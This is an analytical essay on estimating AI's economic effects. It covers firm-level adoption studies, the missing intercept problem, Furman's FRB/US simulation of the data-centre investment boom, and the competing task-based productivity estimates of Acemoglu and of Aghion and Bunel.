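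*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) probably has the best estimate for a broad range of firms. It uses a survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States, matched to company accounts. In the survey, 45 percent of large firms used AI, compared with 24 percent of small ones, so a simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters would partly measure the effect of firm size.

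Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size that had similar innovation, investment, management and outside finance. They used the share of those American firms that used AI as an instrument for the European firm's adoption. That share should reflect how useful AI is to that type of business, and it can't reflect whether the European firm had a good year. They found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent and did not reduce employment. Medium and large firms gained most. The increase came from capital deepening, so it shouldn't go into a model as a 4 percent rise in TFP.

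The instrument deals less well with lasting differences in firm quality. A well-managed European firm is matched with well-managed American firms, which may adopt more AI, but it would probably have been more productive than other European firms even without AI. The true effect could therefore be below 4 percent, despite controls for country, sector and finances. The survey also counts big data analytics as AI.

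*Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) matched Irish AI adopters to similar firms and used difference-in-differences on data from 2013 to 2024. The average gains were small, delayed and short-lived, though larger for some uses, such as marketing. Much of that period came before current AI systems, which may matter a lot because *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) finds that firms' AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade.

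Productivity gains on individual tasks can also fail to raise a firm's output proportionately. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers wrote code more productively, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for revision.

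### The missing intercept

Multiplying the gain per firm by the adopting firms' share of GDP gives the effect on GDP only if AI has no effect on the rest of the economy. For example, if firms that produce 30 percent of GDP adopt AI and each gains 4 percent, the estimate is a 1.2 percent rise in GDP.

The lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates* show the problem with an equation, which for a technology becomes

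output of firm i = α + βxᵢ + γX

where xᵢ is 1 if the firm adopts and 0 if it doesn't, and X is the share of the economy that adopts. β is the adopter's advantage over other firms. γ captures what widespread adoption does to every firm, through competition, prices or the spread of ideas. When researchers subtract non-adopters from adopters, γX cancels, because it is the same for both. The national gain is (β + γ)X, so the comparison leaves out part of the answer. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

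Suppose adopters produce half of GDP, and a perfect study finds that their output grew 10 percentage points more than other firms' output.

| What happened | Adopters | Non-adopters | National gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopters took customers from rivals | +6% | −4% | 1% |
| Non-adopters were unaffected | +10% | 0% | 5% |
| Non-adopters benefited from cheaper supplies and new ideas | +17% | +7% | 12% |

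The study would report the same 10-point effect in all three economies. That figure can be wrong even for the adopters, who gained only 6 percent in the first row. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) corrects it by adding the technology's effect on the comparison group, which is −4 in that row.

The comparison can also miss gains that reach customers as lower prices, because firm data usually record sales in money. If AI lets adopters cut prices by 3 percent and competitors have to match them, revenue per unit falls by 3 percent in both groups. The price cut then doesn't show up as a difference between them, although customers are better off and real GDP may be higher. Graetz and Michaels's estimate of 0.36 points comes from differences between industries, so it too could omit benefits that reached every industry through cheaper goods.

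This problem remains even in a randomised experiment. In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers gave some of 515 start-ups information about how other firms had reorganised around AI, and those start-ups found 44 percent more uses for it than the rest did. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but a start-up that benefits can still take customers from other firms.

One partial remedy is to compare whole markets. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a Chinese e-commerce platform that gave every seller AI tools in 2024. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), those that used the tools raised their monthly sales by 51.6 percent relative to similar sellers that didn't. They could have taken all of those extra sales from rivals, but in product categories where buyers and sellers had found it harder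 to get information, and AI had more to offer, existing firms' total sales rose and more firms entered. Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI expanded these markets. This is good evidence about sales on the platform, but shoppers who spent more there may have spent less elsewhere.

Large effects on adopters can also be hard to see in national data because the adopters are small. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared employment at Danish firms with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11 percent further below trend than at non-adopters. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which employed too few people to noticeably change the national total.

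*Regional Data in Macroeconomics* notes that a boom in one region may affect each other region too little to distort a comparison, yet these small effects can add up to a large national one. National variables such as interest rates may also respond. The market access measure used in the railroad studies accounts for some spillovers between places, but a change that is the same everywhere still cancels out of the comparison.

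### When nearly everyone adopts

These methods need a comparison group that doesn't use the technology. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms already use AI. The firms that don't are increasingly unusual, and their staff may use chatbots anyway. If AI makes each user 10 percent more productive, and 80 percent of workers use it at "adopters" but 30 percent do at "non-adopters", the measured productivity gap is 5 percent instead of 10 percent. Using synthetic control to estimate the effect on a whole country would require a pool of similar countries without AI, which doesn't exist.

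Researchers can still compare heavy users with light ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that industries with more AI adoption have had faster productivity growth, by similar amounts in Europe and the US. They don't claim that AI caused the faster growth.

Comparing countries is worse, because there are few of them and they differ in many ways. Shin and Kang (2026), in *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity*, relate TFP growth to AI adoption in 20 countries. Adoption alone accounts for 31 percent of the variation in growth. When they add their own 1-to-3 score for a population's capacity to think well with AI, and adoption multiplied by that score, the share rises to 86 percent. They describe this as consistent with their theory that AI raises productivity only where this capacity is high.

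Nearly all of the jump comes from the score. In Shin and Kang's printed data, the score alone accounts for about 74 percent of the variation, and the score plus adoption for 82 percent. The interaction, the focus of their theory, adds only about 4 points, and its 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. The score also involved judgement. Shin and Kang raised Israel from 2.33 to 3 because of its start-up culture, and gave South Korea the lowest score although its students came second in the OECD on a problem-solving test. They say they set the scores before looking at productivity, but with 20 countries a few such decisions matter. The growth figures also cover the wrong period for a causal claim about generative AI. They run from 2018 to 2023, so most of that growth came before ChatGPT.

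### What a macroeconomic model can take from these estimates

A modeller could take a firm-level estimate, such as the 4 percent from Aldasoro and colleagues, as the gain at an adopting firm, and use a model to calculate the effects on wages, prices and competitors. That estimate already includes the effect of extra capital, so a model that lets firms invest more in response would count that effect twice.

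A modeller can also use the estimate as a target, by simulating an economy in which some firms adopt, running the same comparison on the simulated firms, and checking whether the gap is about 4 percent. This can rule out some models, but it can't distinguish between the three economies in the table above, which all produce a gap of 10. To choose between them, the modeller also has to compare the model with national evidence. For example, the model shouldn't imply that AI has already raised US productivity a great deal, since Carollo and colleagues find only small effects so far.

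Wolf (2023) describes a way to estimate the missing intercept for economic stimulus. Household studies show how much more some people spend than others when they receive money, and national evidence on government spending helps show how the whole economy responds to extra demand. AI also changes what firms can produce, so evidence about demand can be used to estimate at most part of AI's missing intercept.

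## Simulating the economy without the AI investment boom

A comparison between firms cancels out any effect that AI has on all of them at once. The boom in data-centre construction has many such effects. It raises interest rates, the price of memory chips and the value of people's shares, whether or not they use AI. Economists can capture these effects by running a model of the whole economy twice, once with the boom and once without it. Furman's estimate that data-centre spending has made US GDP about 0.3 percent larger comes from such a comparison. His earlier figure of 92 percent of GDP growth did not subtract imports or spending that would have happened anyway, and did not account for how the rest of the economy would react.

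### What the 92 percent counted

The 92 percent includes office laptops and accounting software along with AI servers, because the US national accounts have no separate line for AI. Lichtenberg (2025) reported the remaining growth under the headline *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, which mentions only data centres. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, credits the 92 percent to AI investments and leaves out Furman's caution that other spending might have made up for half of the loss.

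The share of growth attributed to technology investment also depends on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. A contribution of 1.1 percentage points is 92 percent of the total when GDP grows by 1.2 percent, but 37 percent when GDP grows by 3 percent. GDP shrank in the first quarter of 2025, so the share was meaningless for that quarter.

Economists also disagree about what to count. Rubinton and Patro, who track the boom for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, add research and development and data-centre construction to equipment and software. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) includes power facilities but leaves out communications equipment, because that category also contains mobile phones and broadcasting gear. Company accounts can also mix AI spending with other investment. Amazon invests more than any other technology company, but servers and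 networking made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, and much of the rest was for warehouses and deliveries.

### Taking out the imports

Most of the servers come from abroad, so they add about as much to imports as to investment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) puts AI-related products at 23 percent of all US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023.

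Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, subtracted technology imports from technology investment for the first three quarters of 2025. This lowered the estimated contribution of technology investment to first-quarter GDP growth from over 1 percentage point to about 0.3.

| Points of annualised GDP growth, 2025 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
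| Technology investment, net of imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Total GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

Carpinelli and colleagues put the net contribution at around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, though the rounded figures in the table give about 15 percent. Either way, consumer spending contributed far more. The first-quarter figure may be too low, because companies rushed to import computers before new tariffs took effect. A computer stored in a warehouse counts as an import and an addition to inventories, but not yet as technology investment.

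Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board make a similar calculation every quarter. They multiply each category's share of GDP by its growth in the quarter, then by four to get an annual rate (with a small correction for compounding). If investment in computers is 1 percent of GDP and rises by 10 percent in a quarter, it contributes 0.01 × 10 × 4 = 0.4 percentage points.

Imports are harder, because the accounts don't separate servers for data centres from laptops for households. Soto and colleagues therefore subtract only a fraction of computer imports from investment, equal to the share of capital goods in US imports of capital and consumer goods combined. During a data-centre boom, businesses probably buy a larger fraction of imported computers than that, so this method may subtract too little.

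Their results vary widely from quarter to quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment contributed about 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 after. In the next quarter, the contribution after subtracting imports was 0.73 points, about a third of total growth. For the third quarter of 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that GDP grew 3.4 percent and computer investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. After revisions to the data, however, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that computer and software investment added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

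Subtracting imports can understate AI's contribution to GDP. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Asia, so part of the price of an imported server pays for American work. The national accounts should record that part as an export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may miss some of it. When they measured what technology industries produced instead of what companies spent, they got larger contributions of 0.5 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, though those figures include a lot of work unrelated to AI.

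### Spending that would have happened anyway

Companies bought more computers and software nearly every year before ChatGPT. Treating this spending's whole contribution to GDP growth as an effect of AI means assuming that the spending would have stopped growing without AI.

Panday and Gruenwald, writing for the financial data company S&P Global, estimate that US GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percent larger than it would have been if technology-related spending had grown as it did from 2011 to 2022. Their measure of spending includes software, research and development, and the construction of data centres and power facilities. This is an effect on the level of GDP, so it isn't directly comparable with a contribution to growth. One point of annualised growth in a single quarter raises the level of GDP by about a quarter of a percent, so the three net contributions in the table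 above together raise it by about 0.3 percent.

The estimated size of the boom depends heavily on the years used to calculate the earlier trend, because the boom is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose technology spending was 4 percent of GDP at the end of 2022 and reached 5 percent of 2022 GDP two and a half years later. If spending had been growing by 6 percent a year before the boom, it would have reached 4.63 percent anyway, so the boom is 0.37 percent of GDP. With a trend of 4 percent the boom is 0.59 percent, and with 8 percent it is 0.15 percent. Starting the trend a few years later, or leaving out the pandemic, could easily change the growth rate by two percentage points.

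Comparing spending with its earlier trend also doesn't show why it departed from that trend. Panday and Gruenwald date the start of the boom to 2022 because of both ChatGPT and that year's CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip production. Soto and colleagues warn that baselines from before 2023 become less reliable with time, as other changes accumulate.

The larger weakness of assuming that technology spending followed its trend is that this leaves the rest of the economy unchanged. Furman shows that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell by 22 percent. Home building is also shrinking. Some of this would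 surely have happened without AI. Estimating how much other investment the boom displaced requires a model that includes interest rates.

### Running the Federal Reserve's model

Furman used FRB/US, a model that the Federal Reserve's staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. About 60 of them contain relationships estimated from decades of data, such as how much home building falls when mortgage rates rise. The Fed publishes the code, so anyone can rerun Furman's simulation with different assumptions.

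The shock, or change, that Furman feeds into the model is spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Total spending on these items was about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year, so Furman treats roughly half of it as the boom. His result therefore still depends on the choice of trend. If the model responds in proportion to the shock, counting all of the spending as the boom would roughly double his result.

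He assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports. The share is close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction. The rest is demand for American goods and labour, and the model traces its effects through the economy. Builders and electricians earn more and spend some of it, which raises other people's incomes. Output rises above the level the economy can sustain, inflation rises slightly, and the Fed raises interest rates, which reduces home building and other investment.

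For the Fed's behaviour, Furman uses the model's default rule, which is inertial: the Fed moves its interest rate only part of the way towards a target each quarter. The Federal Reserve (2014) also used an inertial rule, based on work by the economist John Taylor, to show how the model responds to shocks. In its standard form the rule is

interest rate = 0.85 × last quarter's rate + 0.15 × target rate

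The target interest rate rises by 1 point for each percent by which output exceeds its sustainable level, and by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. If output stays 0.3 percent above that level and inflation doesn't change, the target rises by 0.3 points. The actual rate rises by less than 0.05 points in the first quarter and by about 0.14 after a year. If the Fed reacted fast enough to keep output exactly at its sustainable level, the GDP effect would be zero, however much companies spent on data centres. Furman's result therefore depends partly on how quickly the Fed reacts.

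The model also needs an assumption about how people form expectations. Furman assumes they rely on past patterns in the data, so nobody in the simulation plans for a richer future because of what AI can do. FRB/US can instead assume that people foresee the path the model produces. They might then spend more today because they expect higher incomes, but investors would also foresee the interest-rate rises and push up long-term rates immediately. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

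These are Furman's results for the data-centre boom alone. The third column is simple arithmetic, a quarter of the extra spending.

| Case | Extra spending, % of GDP | Spent on US output, % of GDP | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1.3 | 0.33 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| End of 2028, spending stays at its late-2026 level | 1.6 | 0.40 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
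| End of 2028, spending grows by 0.5% of GDP a year | about 2.6 | 0.65 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

In each case the effect on GDP is close to the amount spent on US output, because the extra spending by workers and the drag from higher interest rates nearly cancel. The model's 284 equations therefore give about the same answer as multiplying the size of the boom by the share not spent on imports. The model was still worth running, because nobody could have known beforehand that the two effects would nearly cancel. But the result depends mostly on the size of the boom and the import share, both of which Furman put in himself.

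### How much depends on the import share

With extra spending of 1.3 percent of GDP, the direct demand for US output is

- 1.3 × 0.50 = 0.65 percent of GDP if half of the spending goes on imports
- 1.3 × 0.25 = 0.33 percent if three-quarters does
- 1.3 × 0.10 = 0.13 percent if nine-tenths does

Small errors in the import share matter because the domestic part is the remainder. If the true share is 82.5 percent instead of 75, domestic demand falls by 30 percent. Furman says the trade data point to a share above 75 percent, which would make the effect smaller. The effective share is lower if part of the price of imported servers pays for chip design in the United States. An estimate between 0.1 and 0.5 percent of GDP seems defensible for the data centres alone.

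The effect of ending the boom also depends on imports. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) considers what happens if companies stop buying AI equipment. Investment and imports both fall, and if the two have similar knock-on effects, GDP hardly changes. Cutting data-centre and power-station construction would reduce GDP more, because most of that money goes to American firms and workers.

### The wealth effect of AI share prices

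Furman's estimate doubles to about 0.6 percent when he adds the stock-market boom, and unemployment is then about 0.3 points lower than it would have been. People whose shares have risen tend to spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. (Share prices may also say something about future productivity, but that plays no part in this calculation.)

Econbrowser cites research by Bigot and Espic at the Banque de France, who estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth. At that rate, a $3 trillion rise in share wealth would increase consumption by $81 billion, or about 0.24 percent of GDP. Bigot and Espic attribute about half of the 2 percent growth in US consumption in 2025 to rising share prices.

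That estimate covers all shares, and working out how much of the rise is due to AI requires another counterfactual. Furman notes that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. But investors would have put some of that money into other shares without the AI boom, so the seven companies' total gain overstates AI's effect on the market. On the other hand, AI may have lifted the shares of companies outside this group.

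Byron Gangnes, an economist at the University of Hawaiʻi, estimates that without AI investment and the stock-market gains, growth over the past year would have been weaker by between half a percentage point and just over one point, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026). This is a larger effect than Furman's 0.6 percent, which built up over more than two years. Gangnes also estimates that AI-related share gains have added $255 billion to $509 billion to consumer spending since late 2022, a wide range that shows how uncertain the wealth effect is. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute in Washington, also thinks that share prices have supported spending more than data centres have, and that this support is more fragile.

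If the data-centre boom ended and the share gains disappeared, Furman's model would give roughly the same effects in reverse, but faster. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, well short of a recession. This part of the simulation deserves less trust than the rest because a gradual rise in share prices and a crash need not have equal and opposite effects. A crash can frighten lenders and make companies cancel projects unrelated to AI. Gangnes thinks a sharp fall could push the economy into recession, although he agrees with Furman that there would probably be no recession today if the boom had never happened.

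### Why this says little about long-run output

Furman's simulation includes only the extra demand from AI spending. It leaves out any gain from people using AI at work and anything the new data centres produce once they are running. These omissions may not distort the estimate for 2026 much, since Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity is still small. By 2030, however, the omitted gains could account for nearly all of AI's effect on GDP.

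The economy was already at what the Fed considers full employment when the boom arrived, and inflation was above the Fed's target. Extra demand could then raise output only by getting people and machines to work harder than they can sustain. Suppose the economy can sustainably produce 100, and the boom raises demand to 100.3. For a while firms pay overtime and produce 100.3. Prices then rise faster, the Fed raises interest rates, and output drifts back to 100, but it now includes more data centres and fewer houses. Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips and other inputs to data centres have already risen in price by enough to raise headline inflation. In a deep recession, the same spending would have employed idle workers and raised GDP by more.

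Output can stay higher only if the economy becomes able to produce more. Data centres may do this by adding to the capital stock, which could raise labour productivity, although their effect on TFP is uncertain (FRED Blog, 2026). How much capital the economy adds in the long run is a separate question from how much demand building it creates.

Carpinelli and colleagues argue that the services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them did. A rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building and the power supply. Cloud companies rent one out for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and running it costs around $0.2 million. A rack in constant use at those prices would pay for itself in under a year.

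That seems too good to be typical. The three largest cloud companies took in about $350 billion over four quarters, and Carpinelli and colleagues think most of this probably still came from ordinary cloud services. The large technology companies invested more than $275 billion in nine months of 2025. Some of their data centres serve their own products and earn no rent, but the gap suggests that the average rack earns much less than the advertised price. Revenue from AI services isn't all extra GDP either. When a car manufacturer rents computing power, the payment is a cost of making cars, and GDP rises only if the manufacturer produces more or better cars.

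The demand effect and the productivity effect can move in opposite directions. If American companies imported all their servers and data centre parts, the direct demand for US output would be zero, but the servers would work just as well. If they spent the same money on domestically built data centres that nobody used, the demand effect would be at its largest, but the economy would gain no useful capacity. Furman's 0.3 percent is therefore not evidence for or against a scenario in which AI raises GDP by 8 percent by 2030. Such a scenario depends on how much cheaper AI makes the work people do with it.

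## Adding up savings on individual tasks

Most estimates of AI's long-run effect on productivity multiply four numbers: the share of the economy's work that AI could help with, the share of that work where using AI would be profitable, how much labour it would save there, and labour's share of the cost. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used this formula to estimate that AI would raise TFP by less than 1 percent over ten years. Two months later Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got almost 7 percent.

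### Hulten's theorem

The formula is an application of Hulten's theorem. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, wanted to measure productivity in an economy where industries use each other's products, so that a more efficient steel mill also makes cars cheaper. For an efficient economy, the theorem is

growth of aggregate TFP = sum over all producers of (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × (growth of the producer's TFP)

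Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, give the example of Walmart and electricity producers, which each have sales of about 4 percent of US GDP. If either gets 1 percent more out of the same inputs, aggregate TFP rises by 0.04 percent. The effect is the same even though shoppers could go to another store if Walmart closed and nobody could do without electricity. This is because the theorem is about small changes, and for those it doesn't matter how easily people could switch.

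Suppose a firm spends $100 to make a product, including $10 on one task, and that task gets 10 percent cheaper. If the firm changes nothing else, it saves $1. It could save a bit more by using more of the cheaper task and less of everything else. But the firm was already using the cheapest mix at the old price, where moving a dollar from one input to another would have gained nothing, so after a small price change, adjusting the mix gains very little. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, it saves the firm another 5 cents. If the task gets only 1 percent cheaper, the direct saving is a tenth as large, and the saving from adjusting is about a hundredth as large.

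Baqaee and Farhi's proof extends this to the whole economy. In an efficient economy, the market already allocates labour and materials as well as a planner could, so small reallocations between firms gain almost nothing either, and the GDP gain is approximately the direct saving.

### From industries to tasks

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to tasks instead of industries:

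TFP gain = exposed share × share profitably automated × labour cost saving × labour share

The first two numbers give the share of GDP produced by work for which people use AI. The other two give the reduction in the cost of that work. The labour share is there because AI saves workers' time and leaves the cost of their offices and equipment unchanged. With Acemoglu's numbers,

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

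So people use AI for 4.6 percent of GDP, and it makes that work 14.4 percent cheaper. Acemoglu regards the result as an upper limit. (His first draft had a labour share of 0.57, which gives the 0.71 percent that many articles still quote.)

The economist Tyler Cowen, writing in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, arrived at nearly that:

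0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent over ten years

In this version people use AI for 30 percent of GDP, and it makes that work 23 percent cheaper.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations and lets readers try their own inputs. The ratios between the inputs are 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07, which multiply to about 10. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they can be used to split the gap into shares that add up to 100 percent. The logarithm of the exposure ratio, 3.0, is 1.10, and the logarithms of all four ratios add up to 2.33, so exposure accounts for 47 percent of the gap.

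| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Share of the gap | Acemoglu's result if only this input changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 47% | 2.0% |
| Share profitably automated | 23% | 50% | 33% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 17% | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 3% | 0.7% |

Four-fifths of the disagreement is about how much work AI will affect. The size of the saving on each task, which researchers have studied most, accounts for only a sixth. The labour shares differ only because Aghion and Bunel took 0.57 from Acemoglu's first draft.

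The same multiplication nearly reproduces the TFP results of Korinek and colleagues' more elaborate model. In their middle scenario, where GDP is 8 percent higher, the inputs are 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. (The 0.45 is the fall in the logarithm of cost, equivalent to a 36 percent reduction in cost.) Multiplying these gives 3.2 percent over six years, compared with 3.1 percent in the full model. In their extreme scenario, the multiplication gives 14.4 percent, compared with 13.4 percent in the model.

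Aghion and Bunel also report a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, which they get by setting all the uncertain inputs to their lowest or highest plausible values. They call 0.68 points their median estimate, but it uses a 40 percent saving, which is the top of their range for savings, and 60 percent exposure, which is near the top of their range for exposure. Using the midpoint of every range gives about 0.43 points a year.

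### Which work counts as exposed

Acemoglu's 20 percent goes back to *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). For that paper, people and the language model GPT-4 read descriptions of the tasks in US occupations and judged whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. *GPTs are GPTs* concluded that about 19 percent of workers could see at least half of their tasks affected. Aghion and Bunel give the corresponding share of GDP, which is a different quantity, as 19.9 percent. A study for the International Labour Organization, which also rated tasks, found 18.5 percent in rich countries.

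The 60 percent comes from an IMF study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. Aghion and Bunel concede that the figure isn't a share of GDP but assume that the GDP share would be similar. A job that takes a lot of reading and reasoning can score highly on abilities even if AI couldn't halve the time for many of its tasks.

A looser definition of exposure brings in work where AI helps less, so the average saving should fall as the exposed share rises. Suppose AI saves 40 percent of labour on the 20 percent of work that meets the strict definition, and 10 percent on another 40 percent of work that meets only the loose one. The average saving across all exposed work is then 20 percent, which would cut Aghion and Bunel's total from 6.8 to 3.4 percent. They combined the loose definition with savings measured on tasks that suit AI well, so their estimate is probably too high.

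Exposure thresholds can also distort these estimates. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework and counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. This excludes a job at 45 percent entirely but counts one at 55 percent in full. If many jobs are near the threshold, a modest improvement in AI could move a large part of the economy across it.

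### The 23 percent from computer vision

The share of exposed work that firms could profitably automate comes from a study of cameras and image recognition. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 420 visual tasks, such as checking products for damage. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running one for five years, and compared that cost with the wages it would save.

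"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks with computer vision would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Across all firms, only 23 percent of the wages paid for tasks that computer vision could do went to work that was worth automating.

Acemoglu applied this percentage to all exposed work, which is a big stretch because the vision tasks account for 1.6 percent of US employee pay, according to The Decoder's *Visual AI may change the job market slower than expected*. The costs also differ. Svanberg and colleagues assume in their base case that every firm pays to develop its own system, while an office that wants help with letters can subscribe to an existing chatbot. If a thousand bakeries shared one vision system, the potential saving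 would be $14 million a year, which might well justify the cost of building it.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, refines the estimate by letting firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. This is often the cheapest option because the last few points of accuracy are so expensive. The paper found that about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating when each firm acted alone, which would lower Acemoglu's total to 0.32 percent. The percentage worth automating was much higher when firms across the whole economy shared systems. That seems a much better assumption for language models, which millions of firms already share.

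Aghion and Bunel object that keeping the figure at 23 percent for ten years assumes that the cost of AI won't fall in that time. Svanberg and colleagues had calculated how the percentage would rise as costs fell. From their results, Aghion and Bunel got about 50 percent after ten years if costs fall by 22 percent a year, which is an estimate of the recent decline in computing costs, and about 80 percent if costs halve every year. They chose 50 percent. But a vision system also requires spending on engineers and training data, so its total cost could fall more slowly than the cost of computing.

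Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, note that firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. If falling costs raise the profitable share from 23 to 50 percent, the newly profitable tasks therefore start out with small savings, but Aghion and Bunel apply the full 40 percent saving to them.

### The savings in trials

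Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of the results of two studies. Support staff at a US company handled 14 percent more customer queries with an AI assistant, and professionals finished writing assignments in 40 percent less time with ChatGPT. (Handling 14 percent more queries per hour means spending 12 percent less time on each, so the average time saving is closer to 26 percent.) Acemoglu left out a trial in which programmers finished an exercise 56 percent faster, because the task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included that trial and used 25 percent for the support staff, whose gain had grown to about that after three months. Their average was 40 percent.

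Later trials in ordinary workplaces support the lower number. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen programmers an AI tool that suggested code. Among 4,867 programmers, those with the tool completed 26 percent more tasks. Even with that many people, the range of uncertainty is wide, from about 6 to 46 percent.

All of these studies used AI that is now old. Trials also provide little evidence about tasks on which nobody thought to try AI, and researchers have tended to choose tasks where they expected it to help.

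### Hard tasks, better AI and new products

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high. The early trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, because a good answer exists and people can recognise it. In what he calls hard tasks, such as advising a client whether to settle a lawsuit, the right decision depends on the context and there is no clear measure of success to learn from. He expects AI to save less on these tasks, which lowered the estimate in his first draft from 0.71 percent to under 0.55 percent. The reduction would be about the same if 30 percent of the affected work were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on it as on easy work.

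The main criticism of Acemoglu's estimate is that it holds the AI of 2023 fixed for a decade. The exposure ratings, the cost of vision systems and the trials all describe the technology of that time. A second criticism is that the 0.66 percent covers only AI taking over tasks from people and helping people with their tasks, although in his model AI can also improve tasks that machines already do and create new ones. He argues that generative AI affects different work from the work machines already do, and that some new tasks will be harmful, such as manipulative advertising, which can raise GDP while making people worse off. He also expected no large effect through faster science within ten years. Aghion and Bunel leave out science too, and say their estimate may be a lower bound for that reason.

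Improving what machines already do could matter a great deal. Jones and Tonetti find that the main gain from automation has historically come after the switch, because machines have improved at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. If AI does a task for 27 percent less than a person and its cost then halves, the saving rises to 63 percent. The formula counts only the 27. (When AI merely helps a worker, the worker's time limits how far the cost can fall.)

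The best evidence on how much improvements in AI have mattered comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Because few developers now work without AI, the study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from one year earlier.

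Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes) by about 40 percent. Adding the first kind of agent brought the gain to 140 percent, and using all three tools brought it to 180 percent. So for programming, it was clearly wrong to assume that AI would stay as it was in 2023.

The evidence on hard tasks is mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI agents made experienced developers 19 percent less productive, which fits Acemoglu's argument. They also cite studies of agents that found gains of 35 to 40 percent. Programming may not be typical of hard tasks, because developers can run their code to see whether it works.

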